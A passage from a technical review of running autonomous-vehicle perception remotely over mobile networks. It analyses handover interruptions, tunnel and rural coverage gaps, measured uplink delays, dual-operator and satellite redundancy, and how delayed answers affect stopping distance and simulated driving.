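2. When one of the conditions has held for a set time, the modem sends a report. The usual condition is that a neighbouring cell is stronger than the current one by a set margin.
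3. The current base station picks the new cell and asks its base station to accept the car.
4. Once the new base station agrees, the current one sends the car a handover command. The car stops exchanging data with the old cell.
5. The modem tunes to the new cell, picks up its timing and waits for a slot in which it may transmit. It announces itself, and the new base station replies with a timing correction and permission to send.
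6. The modem confirms, and data flows again.

Data stops flowing between steps 4 and 6 of the handover. Meanwhile, the old base station sends the new one any data it has not yet delivered. In the last step, according to *Large Multimodal Model-Based Environment-Aware Mobility Management* (2026), the operator's core network, which connects its base stations to the internet, redirects the car's traffic to the new cell.

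| Part of the interruption | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Modem processes the command | 10 |
| Modem picks up the new cell's timing signals | up to 5–160, depending on network settings |
| Modem retunes and processes the signals | up to 20 |
| Modem waits for a chance to transmit | up to 170 |

The messages in step 5 usually add only a millisecond or two. Li, Liu and colleagues put the typical interruption at 40 to 60 ms and the worst case at 100 ms or more. The upper limits in the table add up to 360 ms, though an operator is unlikely to pick the slowest setting for everything. These figures come from the 5G standard for cells that use very high frequencies, not from measurements, but they fit older 4G measurements by the equipment maker Nokia, which found a median interruption of 40 ms.

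A 50 ms gap is too short to notice on a phone call, but it can make a 100 ms loop miss its deadline. The fastest offloaded detector in the Luxembourg drives took 62 ms on average, so a 50 ms interruption partway through a round would bring the total to about 112 ms.

Handovers are also frequent. For *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks*, Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues (2025) drove more than 15,000 km across the United States between 2022 and 2024 with phones on Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T, and logged 48,426 handovers. The median gap between handovers was about 3 to 7 seconds. Each operator's phone logged between 14,000 and 19,000 handovers in at least 6,400 minutes of tests, which works out at an average of one every 20 to 27 seconds. The average is longer than the median because handovers come in clusters. If each handover delays one round of a 10 Hz loop, one answer in every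 200 to 270 arrives late, several hundred times the 1 in 100,000 that Parsa and colleagues allow. The true rate of late answers may be lower, because phones on these networks often hold a 4G and a 5G connection at once and a handover may change only one of them.

Operators can adjust when a car's modem sends the signal reports that can lead to a handover, but every setting has drawbacks. If the modem reports too early, the car may switch back and forth between two cells, with an interruption each time. If it reports too late, the car may lose the old signal before the handover is complete. Ghoshal and colleagues found that only 13 to 31% of the reports led to a handover, depending on the operator, and that operators were still changing their 5G settings in 2024.

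### When a handover fails

The handover command travels over the old cell, whose signal is getting weaker. According to earlier 4G research that Ghoshal and colleagues cite, most handovers happen 80 to 230 ms after the last report. A car at 80 km/h covers 2 to 5 metres in that time. On an open road the signal hardly changes over that distance, but behind a building or inside a tunnel mouth it can disappear, so the command never arrives.

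The modem must then rebuild the connection on its own. It first starts a timer and waits in case the old signal recovers. If the timer runs out, the modem declares the connection lost, searches for any cell it can use, synchronises with it and requests to reconnect. If the new base station can fetch the car's details from the old one, the data resumes. Otherwise the car has to set up a new connection, including the security keys. The modem goes through the same search if it receives the handover command but cannot connect to the new cell. Operators can set the timers involved anywhere from tens of milliseconds to several seconds, so a failed handover can easily make a driving loop miss ten or more answers in a row.

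A network can also log a handover as complete when the car is left without data. *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?* (2026) analyses 547 recordings from four operators' 5G networks and looks for handovers that were logged as complete but led to at least a second without any data. For drones flying at 300 metres, this happened after 16.9% of handovers, and the median gap was about 2.2 seconds. One known cause is that the control messages go through but the device fails to get access to the new cell's uplink. Drones at that height receive signals from many distant base stations and make 14.6 handovers per kilometre, compared with about 9.2 on the ground, so a car would probably have fewer such gaps. But an operator that counts only completed handovers would miss the gaps that do occur on the road.

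### Why data arrives in a burst

A modem keeps a queue of data that is waiting to go out. During an interruption the driving software goes on producing images or features, and the queue grows. When the connection returns, the modem sends the oldest data first. The server gets a burst of outdated images, and the newest one, the only one the car still needs, waits at the back. The queue takes this long to clear:

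catch-up time = length of the gap × upload rate / (link capacity − upload rate)

If a car uploads 10.5 Mbps over a 25 Mbps connection and loses the connection for 2.2 seconds, the queued data takes another 1.6 seconds to clear. The car therefore goes 3.8 seconds without a fresh response from the server. If it uploads 20 Mbps over the same connection, the queue takes 8.8 seconds to clear after the same outage. The closer the upload rate is to the connection's capacity, the longer each gap lasts.

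Answers can pile up in the same way as they return to the car, because the old base station forwards any it has not delivered. The car may then receive several driving decisions at once, and it needs the capture time on each to tell which is current.

*TARMM* (2026) describes handovers on an indoor 5G network with five radio units. When a phone moved across the floor while exchanging messages with an edge server, handovers caused short but severe jumps in delay, and some packets never arrived. The paper attributes this to the handover interruption and to buffering.

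The driving software can avoid most of the backlog by keeping only the newest image and discarding the rest. This works only for data it has not yet passed to the modem, because it usually cannot delete anything from the modem's queue. Discarding images also makes H.265 compression less efficient, because after a gap the car has to send a complete image, which is larger than the usual ones.

### The second handover, between servers

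Edge computing adds its own handover problem. The server near the old base station stores data for the car, such as the tracks of nearby road users and the results it reuses from earlier images. When the car moves to a new base station, the operator can either copy this data to a server near that station or keep sending the car's traffic to the old server.

Some of the state is easy to move, since the tracks of fifty road users take up only 1.6 kilobytes. The neural network is much larger. Parsa and colleagues assume 15.6 gigabytes for the part of a vision-language-action model that generates the reasoning, which would take more than 12 seconds to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The new server must therefore have the model loaded before the car arrives. If every small edge site along a road has to keep a large model ready, operators lose part of the saving from sharing GPUs.

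Sending the traffic back to the same server can add little delay, even over a long distance. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) measured mobile connections in and around Copenhagen, using a server in Aalborg, 220 km away. Half of the uploaded packets arrived within about 15 to 24 ms in the city and suburbs. At those delays, a car could cross a metropolitan area and stay with one server. Larger edge sites that each serve many cells would make server changes rare, though the failure of one such site would affect more cars at once.

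When the car has to change servers, the system must choose the next one. *Towards Intelligent Computation Offloading in Dynamic Vehicular Networks* (Dettinger, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that predicts each server's response time and rules out servers whose range the car is about to leave. In a test where a simulated vehicle sent object-recognition requests to real cloud machines, measured response times differed from the predictions by up to 200%, and every offloaded request exceeded its 590 ms limit despite being predicted to meet it. The test tasks took 400 to 750 ms, far too long for a driving loop, and the researchers had switched off the part of the system that learns from wrong predictions. Choosing a server also took time, from 26 ms for ten tasks and ten servers to 550 ms for 1,000 tasks and 15 servers.

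### Tunnels

Rock, soil and concrete absorb radio waves, so signals from outside reach only a short way into a tunnel through its entrances, and less far if the tunnel bends. Satellite links need a view of the sky, so they fail completely inside.

Some operators cover a tunnel with ordinary antennas placed at intervals inside it, and others run a "leaky" cable through it, with slots that let out a little signal along the cable's whole length. *Towards 6G Single-Anchor Vehicle Localization Exploiting Radio-Reflective Road Markings in Tunnel Environments* (2026) simulates a 100-metre tunnel with one base station near the ceiling at its centre and antennas facing both ways.

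If the tunnel's antennas only repeat the signal of an outside cell, the car can drive in without a handover. If the tunnel has its own cell, the handover at the entrance is difficult because the outside signal can fade within a few car lengths. If the tunnel cell has to be stronger for 300 ms before the modem reports it, and the handover command takes up to 230 ms more, the car needs the old cell for about half a second after the new one has become clearly stronger. At 80 km/h, it travels 12 metres in that time. This overlap is short but has to be in the right place, so engineers may add an antenna at the entrance that points outwards over the approach road. A lorry ahead can still block one of the two signals. In heavy traffic, the tunnel cell also gets many access requests at once, because all the vehicles change cells at the same spot.

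The Porto recording lacks the several readings per second needed to show what happens at such a boundary. *Measurement-Driven Early Warning for Resilient 5G NSA Railway Networks* (2025) samples signal strength ten times a second and records handover messages on a stretch of Taipei's Brown Line metro that runs partly underground. A train is an easier case than a car, since it follows the same track every time and nothing overtakes it.

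A car at 80 km/h spends 36 seconds in an 800-metre tunnel. If the tunnel has no antennas, a 10 Hz loop runs 360 rounds in that time without getting a remote answer. Under the limit of one late answer in 100,000, those rounds use up all the late answers allowed in 1,000 hours of driving. In a traffic jam at 20 km/h, the same tunnel takes 144 seconds, or 1,440 rounds.

The gap also lasts longer than the tunnel, because the modem has to find a cell again after the exit. If the software kept queueing data inside the tunnel, the backlog would extend the delay further. At 25 Mbps, 36 seconds of features amount to 900 megabits, and a 35 Mbps connection would need another 90 seconds to clear them while the car went on producing new ones. Tunnels are on the map, so the car can stop offloading before it enters one.

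### What drive tests have measured

Two sets of drive tests in Denmark give the most detailed picture of ordinary roads. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues drove at up to 50 km/h through the centre of Copenhagen, its suburbs and a forest to the north-east, with modems on the country's two main 5G operators. They sent a packet every 2 ms in each direction, about 5 Mbps each way, and collected 7.7 million samples over three days, some of them over satellite links. *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) covers three routes in and around Aalborg, also driven with two operators at once. They were about 5 km long in the city, 32 km in the suburbs and 12 km in the countryside.

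The table gives one-way uplink delays at 5 Mbps in Copenhagen and 4 Mbps in Aalborg. The operators' names are not public, and operator 1 in Aalborg is not necessarily operator A in Copenhagen.

| Route and operator | 1 packet in 10 took longer than (ms) | 1 packet in 100 took longer than (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen centre, A | 40 | 137 |
| Copenhagen centre, B | 29 | 131 |
| Copenhagen suburbs, A | 20 | 28 |
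| Copenhagen suburbs, B | 33 | 212 |
| Forest, A | 148 | 500 |
| Forest, B | 500 | 500 |
| Aalborg centre, 1 | 39 | 275 |
| Aalborg centre, 2 | 23 | 111 |
| Aalborg suburbs, 1 | 51 | 594 |
| Aalborg suburbs, 2 | 34 | 246 |
| Aalborg countryside, 1 | 309 | 10,000 |
| Aalborg countryside, 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The values of 500 and 10,000 ms are the points at which each group counted a packet as lost.

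In Copenhagen the median uplink delay was between 15 and 33 ms on every route, even in the forest. Adding the median for the return path gives a round trip of roughly 30 to 50 ms, which leaves plenty of time for remote inference. But in both city centres, one upload packet in a hundred took more than 100 ms, which is the entire reactive budget. A real upload consists of many packets, and a delay to any one of them can delay the whole upload.

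In the city, most late packets still arrive, as one would expect when data queues during an interruption. In Aalborg's centre, at an upload rate of 1 Mbps, 3.9% of operator 1's packets had not arrived after 800 ms, but only 0.06% never arrived.

Connections are much worse in the countryside. At 4 Mbps, 46% of operator 2's packets took more than 800 ms and 31% did not arrive within 10 seconds. Because the car sent packets at a constant rate, losing 31% is equivalent to about five minutes without service on a 16-minute drive. During forest driving near Copenhagen, 4% of operator A's uplink packets and about 26% of operator B's took more than 500 ms.

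Uploads fail mostly because of the car's transmitter. A base station can send with far more power than a phone or car modem, which may use at most about 0.2 watts. As the signal weakens, the modem raises its power until it reaches that limit. On the rural route, operator 2's modem was at or near its limit more than half of the time. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues found that upload delays jumped when the received signal strength fell below about −101 dBm (a logarithmic scale on which values closer to zero are stronger), from well under 500 ms for most packets to several seconds for many. Downloads were hardly affected. While operator 2's uploads were failing, 99% of its downloaded packets arrived within 133 ms. So streaming video without trouble on a phone doesn't show that a car can upload its camera images on the same road.

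Sending less data helps because the modem can then use a slower, more robust form of transmission. On a second day on the rural route, the group lowered the upload rate from 4 to 0.25 Mbps, and the delay exceeded by 1% of operator 1's packets fell from 1,952 to 93 ms. This favors the later split points in weak coverage, despite the hardware they need in the car. Uploading scene queries at 3 Mbps would be more likely to work on this route than uploading features, which needed 4 Mbps in the Luxembourg drives even at their most compressed.

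Neither Danish group tested the 10 to 25 Mbps that offloading features would often require, and other measurements suggest that networks in many places could not provide it. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026), a study of remote driving, reports upload speeds on several operators' commercial 5G networks that were below 10 Mbps in almost 70% of measurements, below 20 Mbps in 80% and below 40 Mbps in 90%. Downloads were 8 to 15 times faster. The most accurate version of the Luxembourg group's adaptive detector, which needs about 28 Mbps, would have missed its 100 ms deadline in more than 80% of those measurements. Speeds on the Luxembourg and Porto routes averaged 25 Mbps or more, so speed depends heavily on the route.

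*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) compares roadside radio units with a commercial 5G network at the MASA Living Lab, a test area for connected vehicles in Modena, Italy, where a moving car sent video to an edge server. The roadside units delivered nearly 100% of packets within their range, but delivery stopped abruptly beyond it. The 5G network covered the whole route, and its quality rose and fell gradually, which gives the car some warning of a decline.

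All of these studies report the share of packets that were late, but they give less information about how many were late in a row, which matters more to a driving loop. Fifty late answers in a row leave the vehicle without a remote driving decision for five seconds, while fifty spread over an hour are an inconvenience.

### Remedies in the network

The most direct way to reduce handover interruptions is for the vehicle's modem to join the new cell before leaving the old one. Since 2020, the 5G standard has included a procedure for this, called the dual active protocol stack, which aims to cut the interruption to almost nothing. The modem and both base stations have to support it. The modem also has to split its limited power between two cells at the edge of coverage, where it has the least to spare.

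Li, Liu and colleagues propose shortening the interruption instead. In their design, the base station tracks the car as a radar would, using reflections of the station's own signal. The new base station already has the car's position and sends the car a timing signal immediately, so the modem doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled one. In simulations of one vehicle among nine base stations on a map of Shenzhen, the average interruption fell from 43 to about 20 ms. A 100 ms loop could absorb a 20 ms delay in many of its rounds. Neither approach helps a car that has no new cell to connect to.

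### Two operators at once

A car with two modems can send every packet over two operators' networks, and the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this, and of sending half the data over each network without copies. They used their recordings from the second rural day, when both modems were running at the same time. The table shows the uplink delay that 1% of packets exceeded.

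| Upload (Mbps) | Operator 1 (ms) | Operator 2 (ms) | Copies over both (ms) | Half over each (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,952 | 10,000 | 185 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 531 | 10,000 | 50 | 1,511 |
| 1 | 105 | 1,715 | 79 | 891 |
| 0.5 | 123 | 992 | 58 | 264 |

Copies work very well. Splitting the data works badly, because half of the packets still depend on the worse network.

Sending copies of each packet over two networks helps less if both networks fail at the same time. In the Danish countryside, operators often mount their antennas on the same towers. At 4 Mbps, 8.4% of operator 1's packets and 15.3% of operator 2's took more than 150 ms. If the delays had been unrelated, 1.3% of packets would have been late on both networks. The measured figure was 1.6%, and at 2 Mbps almost none were late on both, so the shared towers did surprisingly little harm on this route.

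Sending copies of packets over two operators helped in Copenhagen too. In the city centre, one uplink packet in a thousand took longer than 298 ms with operator A, 245 ms with operator B and 105 ms with both together. In the forest, more than 1% of packets still took over 500 ms with both, because both operators were short of uplink capacity there. Both Danish groups used recordings rather than live connections, although Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues write that earlier live tests gave closely matching results.

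Sending a copy of every packet through a second operator doubles the traffic. A single car can pay for a second subscription, but if every car sends copies, each operator's cells must also carry data from its competitor's cars, and uplink capacity is already the scarcest resource. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues therefore propose sending copies only when the main connection deteriorates, and report that this is nearly as reliable as constant copying. However, the modem reports its signal strength and transmit power only once a second, so a rule based on those values can react up to a second late, or ten rounds of a driving loop. A rule based on measured delay can react faster, but only after packets have arrived late.

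### Satellites and reserved capacity

Satellite links do not depend on nearby towers, so they should fail at different times from mobile networks, but in cities they fail much more often. In central Copenhagen, 17% of uplink packets over Starlink and 21% over OneWeb, two satellite internet services, took more than 500 ms or never arrived. Buildings block the view of the satellites, and Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues noticed that most interruptions came when the car turned at a junction, which is one of the worst places for it to lose its remote detector. In one 90-degree turn, the OneWeb link dropped out for more than 20 seconds, while Starlink came and went at intervals of about a second.

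Trees, bridges and road signs can also block satellite signals on open roads. For *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026), Zhao, Baude and colleagues drove about 500 km in the American Midwest with a Starlink dish on the roof. When something blocks the current satellite, the dish tries others, sometimes several times before one works. Searching the sky for a satellite accounted for up to 45% of total outage time. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) concludes that the service works in a moving vehicle if the application can tolerate occasional outages.

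A satellite link works better when paired with a mobile network. In the forest near Copenhagen, operator A and Starlink together delivered 99% of uplink packets within 423 ms. Neither the two mobile operators together nor the two satellite services together achieved this. Many of those packets would still miss a deadline of 100 or 150 ms, but the slower, deliberative tier could use them.

The last remedy is network slicing, which reserves part of a network for vehicles and so protects them from crowded cells. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a private 5G network built this way with public 5G at Tongji University's test ground for connected vehicles, and published more than 300,000 measurements as *CICV5G*. Where the signal was good, round trips to the cloud averaged about 18 ms, with a maximum of 694 ms. Delays on the private network varied less, and fewer of them exceeded 100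 ms on the faster test road. Speed made almost no difference to delays up to 80 km/h, but long delays were up to 180 times more common at a weak signal than at a strong one.

The vehicles sent only short status messages with their position, speed and heading, so the test gives little evidence of how reserved capacity handles camera data. Zhang and colleagues also removed abnormal delays before fitting a distribution to the rest, so a simulation that uses the fitted curve will leave out the slow cases that matter most for safety. They published a separate set of unusually long delays for researchers to study. In the rural part of the test ground, where the private network's coverage was poor, the vehicle sometimes lost its connection, and reserved capacity did not prevent this.

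## What a late or missing answer does to a moving vehicle

A vehicle keeps moving while it waits for a remote answer, and at 60 mph it travels about 2.7 metres every 100 ms. The risk from this delay depends on how far away the nearest hazard is and how hard the vehicle can brake.

### From delay to distance

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed v when its camera captures an image of a stationary obstacle at distance s. It covers v × T before the brakes come on, where T is the response time. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it needs another v² / (2a) to stop. It avoids the obstacle if

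v × T + v² / (2a) < s

Dividing by v gives the time available for an answer:

T < s / v − v / (2a)

At 60 mph (26.8 metres per second), a vehicle that keeps its speed and course reaches an obstacle 100 metres ahead in 3.7 seconds. A car that brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, needs 51 metres to stop, so it can travel 49 metres, or about 1.8 seconds, while waiting for the server's answer. A truck that manages only 4 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop and can wait about 0.4 seconds.

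| Speed, obstacle at 100 m | Time available, car at 7 m/s² (s) | Time available, truck at 4 m/s² (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 60 mph | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 70 mph | 1.0 | none |

At 70 mph the truck needs 122 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even if the answer came instantly. A typical handover interruption of 40 to 60 ms hardly affects the car at 60 mph but uses up more than a tenth of the time the truck has. A gap of 2.2 seconds, the median after the faulty drone handovers, is too long for either vehicle.

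Distances are shorter in town. A car at 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car has to start braking within 88 ms, which is less than one round of the driving loop. Once that time has passed, further delay determines how hard the car hits:

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × time beyond the limit)

If the answer comes 100 ms too late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. If it comes a full second too late, the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts braking and hits them at 50 km/h.

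The response time T includes much more than the time the neural network takes to run. In a field test for *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) that involved no mobile network, a model called DriveVA ran on a real vehicle with a 1.2-second deadline for each new plan. Inference alone met the deadline, but with input handling and plan delivery included, the median time was 1.5 seconds and all 622 plans were late.

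Recognising the obstacle also takes time. Driving software that braked after a single detection would brake for many false alarms, so it usually waits until several images in a row agree. Sharma and colleagues therefore add a detection delay, counted from the moment the obstacle comes into view:

detection delay + network delay + inference time < s / v − v / (2a)

The detection delay depends on the model, and a more accurate network may recognise a distant obstacle several images earlier. This is the main argument for remote inference in emergency braking.

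### Delayed, stale and missing answers

A delayed answer describes the scene as it was when the sensors captured it. If the software has the capture time, it can correct for much of the delay. The onboard motion sensors record how far the car has moved since then, and the software can shift every object in the answer accordingly. For a stationary obstacle, the corrected answer is as good as a fresh one, but the car has less time to react. Moving road users are harder to correct for because the software has to estimate what they did in the meantime. A cyclist at 5 m/s covers 1.5 metres in 300 ms and may also have turned or braked.

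A late answer creates a different danger when the software treats it as current. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) estimates the position error as the vehicle's speed times the delay, and the direction error as its turning rate times the delay. At 50 km/h with a 300 ms delay, the planner places a stationary obstacle 4.2 metres farther away than it is. In a turn at 20 degrees per second, the same delay also rotates the whole scene by 6 degrees. This shifts a pedestrian who is 20 metres away about 2 metres to the side, enough to make someone standing in the road appear to be on the pavement. The system reports no fault because the detector correctly processed an old image.

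In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models steered a Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a car park over a phone hotspot. The car went no faster than 3.5 m/s, and a driver kept a foot over the brake. With GPT-6 Astra, the only model to finish the course, the car typically moved about 4 metres between the last image and the command based on it. Most of the delay between image and command was the model's reasoning time, a median of 4.9 seconds per command, so the test is evidence about the effect of old images, not about mobile networks.

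In an early version, the models sent a path for the car to follow. During one run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the control software rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path. Shifting the path to the car's current position stopped the rejections but only hid the delay. In the final version, every reply to the model includes a timestamp and the age of the image. Every driving command has an expiry time, after which the car brakes.

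When no answer arrives, the car can hold its last steering and pedal commands, follow the last path it received, or brake. At first, it cannot tell whether the answer is late or lost. If it stops without warning, it can be hit from behind. Steering is also slower from rest. The Corolla's steering motor needed a median of 4 seconds to complete most of a steering change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds while rolling. One model's commands kept running out during the test, and it lost steering time in the turns.

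### One miss and a run of misses

The car's position error after a missed answer grows roughly with the square of the time since the last good one, so a short gap causes very little error. Suppose a car at 10 m/s enters a bend with a radius of 50 metres and its steering stays straight. After 100 ms it is 1 cm off its line. After one second it is a metre off, and after two seconds about 4 metres, which is more than a lane's width.

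A car that follows its last planned path does much better, because the path already includes the bend. The planner usually plans several seconds ahead, and onboard position sensors and a simple controller can keep the car on the path without a neural network. In simulated drives in *ROSE-Drive* (2026), the software deliberately skipped the driving model on about 71% of steps while a feedback controller kept following a path that was still valid. However, the software chose when to skip and kept using current observations in between, whereas a connection can drop at any time.

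A vehicle's planned path has to last until a new one arrives. In a timing test with an early version of DrivingBench, Ramabadran and colleagues repeatedly delayed commands by 400 ms. One such delay was enough for the plan to expire, and the car had no valid plan for 2.7% of its control steps.

A vehicle following its last planned path also can't respond to what other road users do after that plan was made. If a car ahead starts braking at 4 m/s² just after the last answer, it is 2 cm closer than the plan assumed after 100 ms, 2 metres closer after one second and 8 metres closer after two. A pedestrian who steps out during the gap is not in the plan. One missed answer delays detection by one round, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. This delay matters only when the time margin is already small, as in the example with 88 ms to spare.

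Landle, Isenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, quantify the difference between one miss and several. In their system, Conductor, an edge server combines data from a roadside sensor and several cars at a junction, and sends all the cars one shared picture of the traffic. They simulated a left turn across the path of an oncoming car at 13 m/s, gave the turning car perfect detections and varied only their age. A run succeeded if the car didn't crash, didn't brake for a phantom object and kept up at least 60% of its target speed. Nearly all runs succeeded up to an age of 280 ms, half succeeded near 320 ms, and none did above 380 ms.

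In ordinary operation, 95% of the pictures were at most 220 ms old when the car used them. If an update is lost, the car reuses the previous one, which Landle and colleagues count as adding 50 ms of age. One loss brings a 220 ms old picture to 270 ms, which is still safe, and two losses in a row bring it to 320 ms, where half of the runs failed. But the server sends a new picture only every 100 ms, so each loss may add 100 ms, in which case a single loss would bring the picture to 320 ms.

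Randomly dropping 15% of the updates raised the 95% figure only from 220 to 238 ms. At that rate, random losses hit three updates in a row about once in 300 updates, but losses on a real road cluster during handovers and in coverage gaps. A one-second outage would leave the car with a picture about 1.2 seconds old, three times the age at which every run failed.

### Simulated driving with added delay

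Several groups have added delay to complete driving models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran the simulations in closed loop, so each decision moved the car and changed what its cameras captured next.

Weng and Yun tested a network that turns images from one front camera directly into driving commands. With delays up to 100 ms, the car completed 92 to 100% of its routes, and 0 to 25% of the runs had a collision. Collisions jumped at 150 ms. At 200 ms, the car completed at most 8% of its routes, and 83 to 100% of the runs had a collision. Each setting had only 12 runs, but the jump is far too large to be due to chance.

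*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a more gradual decline with a larger model that uses cameras facing in all directions. The model drove three times through the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a set of short drives with difficult situations such as cut-ins and emergency stops. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

| Added delay (ms) | Driving score | Successful routes (%) |
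|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 56.4 |
| 100 | 75.6 | 52.1 |
| 500 | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 0.9 |

In both studies, the car held its last throttle, brake and steering commands while it waited. At delays of 100 ms or more, it made a new decision only when the previous one took effect, so a one-second delay also meant one decision per second. A real car with an onboard controller would follow a path instead of freezing its steering, so these results probably overstate the harm of a steady delay. They are more accurate for a system that receives steering commands directly from a remote computer.

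SWIFT also gives evidence that a slightly old summary of the scene is useful for general context but cannot replace a current view of the road. Its large video model updates this summary once a second, and the summary is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old when the car uses it. A small network adds the current camera images at every step. When those images were masked out, the share of emergency-braking tests the car passed fell from 88% to 62%.

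Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller delay in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*. An earlier driving model was too slow for the simulator's 50 ms steps, so it ran on every second step and repeated its last command in between. With a faster design, they ran the same network both ways. Fresh commands at every step raised the share of the route completed from 82 to 94% and cut red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. The overall driving score did not improve, and the faster design hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for the earlier model. An occasional missed step may be harmless, but missing half of them measurably worsened route completion and red-light violations, even at 50 ms.

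Average delay can also hide the problem. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the UniAD model on the Bench2Drive routes at fixed decision rates. Its score rose only from 33 at one decision per second to 40 at twenty. This is a much smaller change than SWIFT's, perhaps because UniAD drives poorly at every rate tested, so delay can lower its score less. With its real, uneven computing times, UniAD averaged 2.3 decisions per second and scored 31, lower than at any of the fixed rates. The gap is small, and scores at low rates vary by a few points, but there is a plausible cause. The slowest rounds came when UniAD detected a possible collision, which triggered an extra calculation of more than 150 ms, so the answer was late when the car most needed it. Removing the module that triggers the calculation raised the score by 17%, even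 though the model then had less information.

### The emergency-braking study

Sharma and colleagues make the most detailed argument that remote inference can make braking safer. In the CARLA simulator, they placed a stationary obstacle about 300 metres ahead of a vehicle and recorded where the vehicle stopped. They tested a car, a truck and a motorbike at 20, 40 and 60 mph, each with one front camera taking ten images a second. The brakes were always controlled onboard, and only the detector's location changed.

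For both the vehicle chip and a data-centre GPU, Sharma and colleagues picked the most accurate YOLO11 detector that could finish within 100 ms. On the vehicle chip, a Jetson Orin, this was the medium version, which took 95 ms and scored 51.5% in mean average precision. On the GPU it was the largest version, which took 29 ms and scored 54.7%. The GPU was in the laboratory, and they added network delays that they had measured by sending 20-kilobyte images over Wi-Fi and 5G to an Amazon data centre in Los Angeles.

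With the median delay of 22 ms, the remote detector detected the obstacle almost 20 metres earlier than the onboard one, and the vehicles stopped farther from it. With the onboard detector, vehicles travelling at 40 and 60 mph often stopped close to the obstacle or inside the zone the researchers had marked as unsafe.

The faster remote answer explains little of this lead. It took about 51 ms, against 95 ms onboard, and a vehicle at 60 mph travels 1.2 metres in the 44 ms between them. Nearly all of the 20 metres came from the larger model recognising the obstacle when it was smaller in the image. The onboard chip could run the same model in 126 ms, which is 26 ms over the limit. With a somewhat faster chip, or a limit of 150 ms like the one Schafhalter and colleagues use, the vehicle could have run the largest detector itself, and most of the lead would have disappeared.

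Sharma and colleagues then raised the network delay to 55–65 ms, which they treat as rare. The remote system still worked at lower speeds, but a truck at 60 mph braked too late. With delays at or beyond the 99th percentile, trucks also failed at 40 mph. At 60 mph, a truck travels only about a metre in the extra 40 ms or so, too little to use up a 20-metre lead. The truck must already have been close to its limit, as expected from the stopping condition.

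Delays of 55 to 65 ms are also more common on the road than in this test. In the Danish city centres, one upload packet in a hundred took 111 to 275 ms in one direction alone.

The remote system became unsafe at 60 mph when other programs shared its GPU. The onboard system failed at both 40 and 60 mph with very little extra load, because its chip slowed down sharply. At 40 mph, both detectors detected pedestrians, for whom early warning matters most, later than bicycles or cars, and the remote detector's advantage shrank.

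The study includes no outages, so every request gets an answer. The obstacle never moves, and the vehicle has no radar or lidar, either of which could detect a large stationary object without a neural network. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that moving obstacles would require tracking and prediction, and that real vehicles combine several sensors. They do not claim that remote inference is always better.

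### Earlier detection against longer delay

If a remote detector spots an obstacle from farther away than the onboard one, the vehicle gains time equal to the extra distance divided by its speed. An extra 20 metres gives it about 0.75 seconds at 60 mph and 1.1 seconds at 40 mph. If the remote detector really has that lead, it could take half a second longer than the onboard one and the vehicle would still brake earlier. Delays from handovers, busy cells and the slower packets in the Danish city centres would mostly fit within that margin. People who reject remote inference because networks add delay often overlook this strong argument.

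Image quality matters as well as speed. The car ran more red lights when Weng and Yun shrank the camera images to three quarters of their size, because a traffic light fills only a few pixels. A version that switched to full-size images near traffic lights ran 15 red lights, compared with 42 for one that always used the smaller images. The switching version had no collisions.

However, the lead is fixed, while the delay on a mobile network varies. During a 2.2-second gap, a car at 60 mph travels 59 metres, three times the lead. In a tunnel without antennas, the remote detector has no lead. The argument for the better model therefore holds only while something limits the delay, which a mobile network does not do by itself.

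Conductor's simulated driving tests show the same trade-off between detail and delay. Landle and colleagues compared three ways of building the shared picture at a busy junction where parked vehicles hid the oncoming car. In the simplest, each car sent only a list of the objects it had detected. The lists arrived on time but often missed the hidden car, and 4 of 10 runs succeeded. The second combined detailed sensor features from every car, which revealed the hidden car, and with little traffic all runs succeeded. With 12 units sharing the server, however, the picture was about 350 ms old when it arrived, and only 1 run in 10 succeeded. The third used features from fewer cars so that the picture arrived in time, and 9 of 10 runs succeeded.

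So the better view did worse than the poor one once its delay exceeded the 300 ms limit by about 50 ms. That limit applies at 50 km/h and comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles. At 100 km/h, Landle and colleagues put it at 143 ms. Each case had only ten runs, but crossing and overtaking scenarios gave almost the same results.

None of these studies measured how often a gap in the answers coincides with a hazard, so they don't show whether earlier detection prevents more collisions than missing answers cause. Gaps and hazards probably coincide more often than chance, because UniAD was slowest when it detected an obstacle, satellite links in Copenhagen dropped out mostly when the car turned at a junction, and a crowded mobile cell usually means crowded streets.

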